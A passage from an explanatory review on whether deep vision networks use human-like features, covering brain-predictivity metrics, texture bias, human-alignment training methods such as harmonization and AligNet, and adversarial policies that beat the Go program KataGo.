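
the linear fit gives the units weights of 1 and −1 and predicts the neuron perfectly. The fit chooses its own weights, which can be completely different from those the network uses to reach its answer.

In ordinary photographs, the layer could predict the neuron's responses without any information about shape. Suppose that half the pictures show cows and half show camels, with 95% of each on their usual background. Shape and background then have a correlation of $0.95-0.05=0.9$, so $h_2$ alone explains 81% of the neuron's variance. With randomly assigned backgrounds, it explains none. Testing on new pictures from the same collection would not reveal the problem, just as an i.i.d. test does not reveal a shortcut.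 *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* notes that researchers often fit and test their models on the same type of picture, although a good model of a neuron should predict its responses to any type.

In real networks too, a good fit to brain data can depend little on particular units. Some areas of the human brain respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and so do some network units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that these selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of those brain areas. Researchers tested this by removing all the selective units from a layer before fitting it to the brain areas, and separately by fitting with only those units. Predicting the brain's face area well therefore doesn't prove that the network's face units work like it.

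*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* also reports that every network design tested, though very different from the others, predicted human visual areas equally well after being trained and fitted to the brain data. This could be evidence that the designs learn common features or that the fit is flexible enough to hide their differences, and the score can't be used to tell which.

A fit is more informative when it can use only a limited number of units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two models may make identical predictions for every image but store the necessary information in different formats. The paper limited the fit in this way and found that, in visual area V1, a random model narrowed the gap to a trained one only when the fit could use hundreds of units. A score based on all the units would have made the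 two models look more alike.

The strictest approach discussed in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) matches each network unit with a single neuron. In the cow example, the unit closest to the shape neuron is $h_1$. If backgrounds are random, $h_1$ alone explains 50% of the neuron's variance, while both units together explain 100%. But one-to-one matching may be too strict, because even two animals with the same features might distribute them differently among their neurons.

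The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that prediction scores such as Brain-Score cannot replace causal explanations, which require researchers to manipulate the parts of a system. Researchers could easily do this with the cow network, where changing $h_2$ changes the answer but changing $h_1$ does not.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested how well IT responses predict each network unit, the reverse of the usual fit. In the cow example with random backgrounds, the shape neuron explains half the variance of $h_1$ and none of the variance of $h_2$. Average reverse predictivity is therefore 25%, although forward predictivity is 100%. Reverse predictivity is lower because the network also encodes the background, which the forward score does not detect.

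This asymmetry also appeared in real networks. Models that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict. Prediction between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions, so the method alone does not seem to produce the asymmetry.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), it used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and planes, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations.

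Muzellec and Kar call a network's units "common" if activity in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex predicts them well, and "unique" if it does not. In a related conference report, *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, they compared units with recordings from 288 sites in two macaques and with the answers of 80 people. The task was to tell two kinds of object apart, and it covered all 45 pairs of ten kinds. The 10% of units that best matched IT predicted human and macaque performance better than the 10% that matched it least. This was true of AlexNet, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

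These results are more detailed than a forward score because they show that a single network can contain both brain-like and unfamiliar features. However, 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT. A unit may look unique because the electrodes missed the neurons that share its feature, or because the brain encodes the feature in a form that a linear fit cannot recover. The comparison between monkeys makes these explanations less likely but does not rule them out, since network units might be harder to recover from a small sample than neurons.

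It is also uncertain how much the networks depend on their unique units. Kar thinks the findings suggest that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. Researchers could test this by switching off the unique units and counting the extra mistakes. If accuracy hardly changed, these units would matter little for recognition.

### Texture codes in the visual cortex

The features that brains and networks share may be mostly textures. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner studied areas of the human brain that respond strongly to certain categories. They compared responses to photographs of objects with responses to synthetic images that had similar visual features in scrambled arrangements. Activity in these areas distinguished one category from another but not the photographs from the scrambled versions, even though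 people notice the scrambling at once. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to arrangement.

*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a similar result for macaques. The researchers varied the shape, texture and pose of unfamiliar objects independently and recorded from IT. The neurons carried information about both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode. When the researchers used the neural responses to decide which of two objects matched a sample, the responses favoured the object with the same texture over the one with the same shape, about as strongly as networks did.

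These findings complicate the usual contrast between people, who rely on shape, and networks, which rely on texture. If the human visual cortex resembles the macaque's in this respect, it supplies features much like a network's, and people's preference for shape must come from further processing. The macaque researchers suggest that this processing may happen after IT. In that case, a network could match IT closely and still make very different decisions from a person because it lacks the later steps.

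Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested how much textures contribute to neural predictivity. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who saw 200 photographs, each in three versions:

- the original picture
- a synthetic texture made from it, in which people could no longer recognise the object
- the object alone, without its background

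Each version appeared 20 times, for 100 milliseconds each. The researchers then fed the same images to five types of network. The networks' activations for an original photograph predicted people's brain responses to it only marginally better than the activations for its texture did. The match was closest when people looked at the textures. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain responses largely because both networks and brains are sensitive to texture.

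Scalp recordings mix activity from many brain areas, so they could easily miss features that only one area encodes. Participants also viewed the images passively, so it is unclear which features they would have used in a recognition task. The researchers made the textures with VGG-19, which is closely related to one of the five networks they tested. This could have preserved features that networks respond to especially well, but it does not explain why human brain responses also fitted those features. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title and notes that networks with higher recognition accuracy do not reliably predict brain responses better.

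One might then expect networks with high Brain-Scores to organise textures as people do. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, found no sign of this. They used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, bumpy and woven. For each photograph they calculated a network layer's *Gram matrix*,

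$$G_{ij}=\sum_m F_{im}F_{jm},$$

where $F_{im}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $m$. The matrix records which features tend to occur together but discards where they occur. An algorithm then grouped the photographs into 47 clusters by the similarity of their matrices.

If the clusters had matched the human classes exactly, knowing a photograph's cluster would have given $\log_2 47\approx5.5$ bits of information about its class. The best of 12 convolutional networks reached about 2.7 bits. The correlation between this measure and the neural part of Brain-Score was −0.165, not significantly different from zero.

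With 12 networks, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.45, so the experiment can rule out a very strong positive relationship but not a moderate one. The human classes also depend on words like "bumpy", but neurons may respond to textures that people would find hard to name. A network could therefore share the brain's texture features without grouping them the way people describe them.

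### Maps of what people find important

Importance maps are more direct evidence about decisions than neural predictivity is. Linsley and colleagues describe an online game called ClickMe, in which people teach a virtual student to recognise an object by highlighting the parts of a picture that identify it. Different people highlighted much the same parts, and these parts helped people recognise objects more than areas that merely stand out visually did.

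To make a comparable map for a network, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's decision. They smoothed this map and correlated it with the human map of the same picture. The match first improved with accuracy, as neural predictivity had. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest to people and captured about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less well.

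In the examples that Linsley and colleagues show, an ordinary vision transformer often relied on backgrounds and watermarks that mattered less to people. This supports the shortcut view, since a watermark has no bearing on what an object is, and counts against the expectation that greater accuracy makes networks use human features. They reversed the trend with *harmonization*, which trains a network to match human importance maps as well as to give the right label, so the networks' design does not make the mismatch unavoidable.

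The two kinds of map measure slightly different things. People marked the regions they thought would help a student, which may differ from the regions they use themselves. The network's map shows where its answer is sensitive to small changes, but a network may depend on a large region without being very sensitive to any one pixel in it. Adversarial training directly reduces this sensitivity, which may have helped the ResNet-50 rank first. A better check would be to hide the regions that people marked and compare how much accuracy people and networks lose.

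### The odd one out

A network might organise objects as people do even if it recognises them by different cues. To test this, researchers use an *odd-one-out task*, in which a person sees pictures of three objects, such as a guitar, an elephant and a chair, and picks the one least like the other two. The choice implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. The pictures come from THINGS, a collection that covers 1,854 kinds of object.

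Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared networks with 1.46 million such answers from 5,301 people. They gave the same three pictures to a network and calculated the similarity of each pair of representations $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$S_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|_2\,\|x_j\|_2}.$$

The network's choice was the picture left out of the most similar pair. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time. The best possible model would agree with them at most about 67% of the time, because people disagree with one another. Nearly everyone would separate a candelabra from a cat and a dog, but there is no obvious answer for a candelabra, a knife and a table.

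Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 1% of the differences. Muttenthaler and colleagues then changed one aspect of the networks at a time:

| What differed between networks | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Design, with the same training objective | Little, despite large differences in ImageNet accuracy |
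| Width or depth | No consistent improvement |
| Training objective, with the same design | Large |
| Larger and more varied training data, or captioned pictures | Substantial improvement |

Among networks that learned without labels, those that learned by contrasting different pictures, such as SimCLR, matched people more closely than several others. These results support part of the optimistic view, since richer data brought networks closer to people, but they count against the idea that making a network larger or more accurate is enough to do the same.

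Muttenthaler and colleagues also asked whether networks contained the right information in the wrong proportions. They learned a matrix $W$ that transforms every representation, so that the similarity of two objects becomes $S_{ij}=(Wx_i)^\top(Wx_j)$. For three objects $i$, $j$ and $k$, the model's probability that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair is

$$p=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

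If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to a candelabra, the probability of choosing the candelabra as the odd one out is $e^2/(e^2+2)\approx79\%$. The researchers adjusted $W$ to make people's choices as probable as possible. For example, the matrix can enlarge the differences between living and non-living things and shrink differences in colour.

The transformation substantially improved agreement on pictures that the researchers had not used to find it. It also worked for two other sets of human judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. So the networks must already have represented many properties that people care about. But as with the fit to neurons, the new weights came from human data, so the improvement does not show that the networks originally weighted these properties as people do.

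Networks represented food and animals well but were weaker on sports-related and royal objects, especially when trained only on ImageNet. People associate a crown with a throne because of what they know about monarchs, and little in the objects' appearance shows the connection.

Another study led by Mahner, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined which properties underlie the choices. According to a summary on the Max Planck Society's page *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, the researchers used about five million human judgements of the 1,854 objects and collected similarity judgements of the same pictures from several networks. They then used one algorithm to extract the main dimensions from both sets of judgements. Some dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "white", some concerned meaning, such as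 "animal-related", and many combined the two.

People relied mainly on meaning, whereas networks relied more on visual properties such as shape and colour. Mahner and colleagues call this difference a *visual bias*. It does not imply that people and networks recognise objects by different features, since a person may recognise a guitar by its outline and still group it with a drum because both are instruments. People can also use their knowledge of what the objects are for in the task, while many of the networks had learned only to label pictures.

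The researchers also examined individual dimensions, one of which seemed to represent animals. They checked such dimensions by finding the parts of a picture that activated them, generating new pictures to activate them strongly, and altering pictures to remove them. The dimensions passed all three tests. But compared with its human counterpart, the animal dimension left out many pictures of animals and included many pictures without any. A network's feature can therefore look like a human concept in the clearest examples and still apply to a different set of things.

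## Does training on human data or human-like experience make networks robust?

If networks are fragile because they use features that people do not, training that makes their features more human should make them more robust. Researchers have tried several kinds of training that might do this, including training on pictures in which texture does not help identify the object, on human judgements of similarity, and on images blurred to imitate a baby's vision. A gain in robustness would not by itself confirm the idea, because each kind of training also changes something else. For example, it may add variety to the pictures or make the network less sensitive to every small change.

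### Stylised pictures

To make networks rely on shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps a cat's outline but replaces its fur with unrelated brushstrokes, so small patches contain little useful information. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 70% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10% when trained and tested on the stylised ones. ResNet-50 reached 79% on the stylised images after training on them.

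The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures relied more on shape than the ordinary version and coped better with almost every distortion tested, including noise and changes of contrast, although it had seen none of them in training. It did worse with blur, possibly because the stylised pictures have so many sharp edges, and its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version. A second network, trained on both kinds of picture, reached 74.6% on ordinary photographs and had an overall error score of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary version. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these gains to the greater reliance on shape, since noise, rain or snow can easily disrupt a texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable.

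But repainting also makes the training pictures more varied, and variety alone might make a network robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested this by encouraging the use of shape without adding new styles. They reduced photographs from 20 ImageNet categories to edge maps, which show outlines without texture. They trained a ResNet-18 on these maps, then on a mixture of the maps and the original photographs. They trained other versions on stylised photographs, stylised edge maps, or combinations of these, again with ordinary photographs in the second stage. All the networks classified about 87% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

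The table gives their answers to 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy across 15 kinds of corruption. The shape bias is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
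| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues found that training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the one trained only on ordinary photographs. Results were similar in three other network designs, where stylised photographs raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 16 to 20 points and edge maps did not raise it. The researchers conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

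They measured shape bias by counting shape answers. The usual ratio does not predict robustness either. The network trained on stylised photographs has the highest ratio, which might seem to support the original explanation, but edge maps raised the ratio from 22% to 75% without any benefit, and the most robust network had a ratio of only 63%.

Taking the styles from other photographs in the same 20 categories worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

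A network might use shape on edge maps and cue-conflict images but rely on other features in a noisy photograph. The experiment therefore shows that giving more shape answers does not by itself make a network robust, but it cannot show whether using shape makes people robust.

Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks already have robust features but give them too little weight. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used blurred pictures to retrain only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal features. Its accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Doing the same with stylised pictures raised the number of cue-conflict images it classified by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. This shows that a network can become much better at handling a distortion without learning an entirely new set of features. It isn't evidence of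 robustness to new distortions, because the network was trained on the same blur it was tested on.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training uses no human data, yet it makes networks more human-like by several measures. It raises shape bias, leads to metamers that people recognise more often, and brings the network's mistakes and importance maps closer to people's. In the 2021 distortion study, however, it lowered accuracy on altered pictures, and a 90-degree rotation caused a large further loss. This is evidence against the idea that human-like features make networks robust in general, since adversarial training should then also help with noise, blur and rotation.

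Results for a vision transformer are also mixed. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, quote figures from a survey by Liu and colleagues. Adversarial training raised the transformer's accuracy from 32.8% to 50.7% on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects, and from 34.3% to 36.6% on images with simulated corruptions. But it lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 8.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and from 75.7% to 73.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

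Tsipras and colleagues' example with 10,000 weak coordinates and one strong one shows how resistance to attacks can come at the expense of resistance to random noise. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every coordinate. The noise mostly cancels out in the average of the weak coordinates, whose standard deviation rises only from 0.01 to 0.014. The average is then right with probability $\Phi(0.03/0.0141)\approx98.3\%$. Nothing cancels out for the single strong coordinate, which has a value of 1 or −1. Its sign is now right with probability

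$$0.95\,\Phi(1)+0.05\,\Phi(-1)\approx80.7\%.$$

| Rule | No change | Attack of 0.06 per coordinate | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| Strong coordinate | 95% | 95% | 80.7% |

In this example, adversarial training makes the network ignore many faint features that would have been reliable under random noise and rely on one that noise can easily reverse. Real photographs are more complicated, but the calculation shows how dropping features people cannot see can make a network more robust to adversarial changes and less robust to random noise.

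### Harmonization

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained networks directly on human data. They used the ClickMe maps of what people find important. Harmonization adds to the usual loss a penalty for differences between the human map $\phi$ and the network's own importance map $g$:

$$L=\lambda_1\sum_{i}\Big\|z\big(P_i(g)\big)^{+}-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+}\Big\|_2+L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2.$$

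$P_i$ shrinks a map to a coarser scale, and the sum covers several scales because people's clicks are not accurate to the pixel. The function $z$ gives every map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0, so only the more important areas count. The last term keeps the weights small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. If people mark a dog's face but the network's answer depends on the grass, the network can reduce the loss by becoming more sensitive to the face and less to the grass. Pictures without a human map contribute only to the other two terms.

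The researchers scored each network by the correlation between its maps and people's, divided by the agreement between two halves of the human participants. The best of 84 networks with ordinary or other published training scored 38%. Harmonization raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Three convolutional networks also matched people much better after harmonization, although one hardly gained in accuracy.

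The harmonized transformer also behaved more like people on a test it had not been trained for. Participants saw pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, whereas the ordinary transformer needed more of the picture. Harmonization therefore changed both the maps that the loss function measured and how the network used the visible parts of an object.

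These results concern ImageNet pictures and partly hidden versions of them. Fel and colleagues expected harmonization to improve predictions of brain responses, but left testing this for later work. Their experiment is evidence that human-like importance maps need not reduce accuracy, but they did not test adversarial attacks, so it does not yet show that such maps make a network hard to fool.

It also does not establish why accuracy improved. ClickMe maps tend to favour the centre of a picture, because that is where photographers put the object. The average of all the maps, used as the prediction for every picture, matched people at least as well as half of the 84 networks did. A network could therefore improve its score somewhat by ignoring the edges of the picture. Training another network with each human map assigned to the wrong picture would preserve this preference for the centre,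 along with any benefit from smoother maps, but remove the information about where features such as a dog's face are. Other changes to the training could also have contributed to the gain. The researchers checked that their training settings without harmonization gave the published accuracy for two of the convolutional networks, but they do not report this check for the transformer, which had the 4% gain.

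### AligNet

Human judgements of similarity offer another kind of training data, but people's odd-one-out choices cover too few pictures for retraining a large network. In AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues used them to produce millions of artificial judgements:

1. As in their earlier study, they fitted a linear transformation to a network's representations. The network was SigLIP, and the aim was now to reproduce how people's answers were likely to be divided. This raised the network's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the maximum of about 67%. The transformed network became the "teacher".
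2. They sorted the ImageNet training photographs into clusters by the teacher's representations. They then drew ten million groups of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each group, the teacher gave the probability that each of the three pairs was the most similar.
4. They fine-tuned other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

If the teacher's probability for a pair is $p$ and the student's is $q$, the student's loss is

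$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{groups}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}}p\,\log\frac{p}{q}\;+\;\lambda\,\|\theta^{*}-\theta\|_2^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of groups in a training step. The second term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their values $\theta^{*}$ before fine-tuning, so that it does not lose what it already knows.

Before fine-tuning, one vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Given a lizard, a dog and a leaf, such a student might assign a probability of 0.7 to grouping the lizard with the leaf, 0.2 to the lizard with the dog, and 0.1 to the dog with the leaf. If the teacher assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the first part of the loss is $0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx0.91$. It falls to zero when the student's three probabilities match the teacher's.

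A student might improve just by copying a better network, so the researchers also trained students on judgements from the original SigLIP, without the human data. The table shows agreement with people's odd-one-out choices.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | Teacher without human data | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
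| A smaller SigLIP | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

Copying accounts for about half of the first student's improvement and little or none of the improvement in the other two. The human data clearly made these networks' similarities more like people's.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then froze the students and trained a linear classifier on their representations. In the BREEDS tests, the classifier learns a category such as "dog" from some breeds, like Dalmatians, and must recognise others, like poodles. AligNet improved every student's accuracy on BREEDS. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by an average of 5.6 points and up to 9.5. The average gains were smaller on simulated corruptions (1.8 points) and artistic pictures (1.4 points), and the SigLIP students got slightly worse. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, gained little or nothing on these tests, including ImageNet-A.

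The pattern makes sense if AligNet mainly changes how a network organises concepts. Knowing that poodles are like Dalmatians helps a classifier extend the category "dog", but doesn't help it find a poodle under heavy noise. BREEDS is also very similar to the students' training task. Both use ImageNet photographs, so a student could have learned to place poodles near other dogs before the test. A randomly initialised network trained only on AligNet's judgements did as well as the other students on two of the four BREEDS tests, although it was far behind them on most other tasks.

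ImageNet-A is better evidence of robustness because it was not the source of the training groups. Estimating how much of the gain comes from human judgements requires comparing it with the gain from the teacher without human data. The SigLIP network behind the teacher also improved on BREEDS after fine-tuning on AligNet, which suggests that the human data matter, because this network is unlikely to have gained by copying a stronger one.

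A network might judge similarity exactly as people do and still identify a lizard by the leaves around it, because odd-one-out choices contain little information about which parts of a picture show what an object is. ClickMe maps contain more of that information, so training on both kinds of data would better test whether human features make networks robust.

### Learning to see like a baby

Newborns see a blurry, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature, whereas networks usually train on sharp, colourful pictures from the start. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) used decades of research on children's eyesight to design a training schedule in which sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour develop as they do in people. The resulting networks relied on shape more than any previously reported. They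 were also better at recognising abstract shapes and at resisting image corruptions and adversarial attacks. The paper attributes these results to how the networks learned, not only to the amount they learned.

A blurred picture has no fine texture, so a network trained first on blurred pictures has to use coarser features. This might affect which features it uses later, just as networks in another experiment relied less on a texture cue that had been unreliable at the start of training. But practice with blur and low contrast could make a network robust to them regardless of the order of the pictures. Hermann and colleagues raised shape bias by adding blur, noise and colour changes throughout training, without a developmental sequence. To isolate the effect of the sequence, researchers could train a second network on the same pictures in random order and a third in reverse order, from sharp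 to blurry.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) tested three aspects of infant vision separately and together. It trained networks without labels on videos of objects, imitating the development of colour vision, the development of sharpness, and the smooth changes that infants see over short periods. Each aspect improved robustness to corruptions on its own, as did all three together. A benefit from smoothly changing scenes would be more interesting than one from blurred training pictures, which is unsurprising if the test pictures are also blurred, because it would be harder to explain as practice on the test distortions.

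Children also see objects from many sides as they move around. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks trained on multiple views of natural scenes. Without further training, these networks matched human accuracy at judging the three-dimensional shape of unfamiliar objects, which Bonnen and colleagues describe as a first. The networks' responses also predicted which judgements people got wrong and how long people took to make them.

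This is good evidence for part of the optimistic view, because the networks came to resemble people in their judgements of shape without learning from people's answers in the task. It does not show robustness, though, and the same networks could still fail when someone adds noise or an adversarial perturbation to the views. Testing this would be especially informative because multi-view training is not practice with distorted pictures.

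### Separating human features from side effects

Greater variety in training explains the existing results on noise, blur and similar corruptions better than human-like features do. Although edge maps made networks use shape, they didn't make them robust, and AligNet greatly increased agreement with people but had little effect on performance on corrupted pictures. Human judgements may help more when networks are tested on unfamiliar members of a known category, but it is hard to say by how much because AligNet's training is similar to BREEDS.

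A good control would give a second network the same side effects without the human information:

| Training | Possible side effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised pictures | More varied pictures | Equally varied pictures in which texture still predicts the label |
| Adversarial training | Less sensitivity to all small changes | An equally strong penalty on sensitivity, without adversarial examples |
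| Harmonization | Smoother maps that favour the centre | Human maps assigned to the wrong pictures |
| AligNet | Copying a strong network | The same teacher without human data |
| Developmental sequence | Practice with blur and low contrast | The same pictures in random order |

Each network and its control should have the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the test should use distortions absent from both networks' training, such as the mosaics and stickers in LAION-C. Researchers could also vary the amount of human information, for example by assigning a quarter, half or all of the ClickMe maps to the right pictures. If human features cause robustness, accuracy on the new distortions should rise with the share of correct maps. If accuracy doesn't change with that share, the benefit must come from something else in the training.

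## Does the pattern hold for Go programs and language models?

Go is a good test of whether the contrast is limited to vision. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs are far stronger than any person. Both sides know exactly where every stone is, and the rules determine the winner, so what counts as a mistake doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the right label.

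### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to the weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They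 then trained another, which found a weakness that search did not remove:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best people at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but it clearly won far more often than a weak player should.

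The attacking program is weak enough that human amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned its method by studying its games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

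KataGo remains very hard to beat by ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a July 2026 match, but with a two-stone head start in each game. He won the deciding game by concentrating on territory rather than fighting. An amateur who knew KataGo's weakness could beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start. However, the two men faced different versions of KataGo, and its developer had trained the later one against the weakness.

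### Counting liberties around a ring

A *liberty* is an empty point next to a group of connected stones, and the opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. In the attack, the adversary builds a small group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring and begins to fill its liberties. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before losing the ring.

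David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer can pass information only between neighbouring points. A simple way to count liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total it receives from one side and pass the result on. In simplified form, if stone $i$ has $l_i$ liberties, its total after $t$ layers is

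$$M_i^{(t)}=l_i+M_{i-1}^{(t-1)},\qquad M_i^{(0)}=0.$$

In a straight row, the totals stop growing once the count has travelled from one end to the other, but in a ring the count keeps going around and adds the same liberties again. If 20 stones in a ring have four liberties between them, each total is 4 after 20 layers, 8 after 40 and 12 after 60, so a group close to capture would look safe.

Wu tested the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. The error generally disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues found related evidence by comparing the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activations were similar until layer 26, where a few channels differed strongly. Training against the attack changed the same channels.

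The post's author doubts that this is the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replies that those problems lack the large ring his explanation requires. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

He also estimates that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A method that fails only on them would therefore work in more than 99.9% of the games KataGo learned from. Such a method fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, but it is unlike recognising a cow by the grass. If Wu is right, KataGo uses liberties, the feature people use, but computes them by a method that fails for one shape. The question of whether it has the human feature then has no simple yes or no answer.

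The post presents the failure as evidence against Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, because liberties are a basic concept in a game with few concepts. It adds that the problem would be minor if KataGo had one or two errors that further training could remove, and much worse if new attacks could always expose another.

### Defences and new attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start at most a few tenths of a per cent of the training games from positions with rings. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was to train a new program with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network. This program reached the level of top human players when it searched enough.

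The first two defences worked well against the adversaries used in training. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program, and the table shows how often these won by attacking a ring. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
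| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with further training of this kind, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These differences seem subtle to people and don't make the attack harder for them to stop, but the programs' defences against one version did not carry over to the next. Another adversary exploited a weakness that did not involve a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search.

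These results favour the more worrying possibility in the post, but the defences helped somewhat. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training against any fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program.

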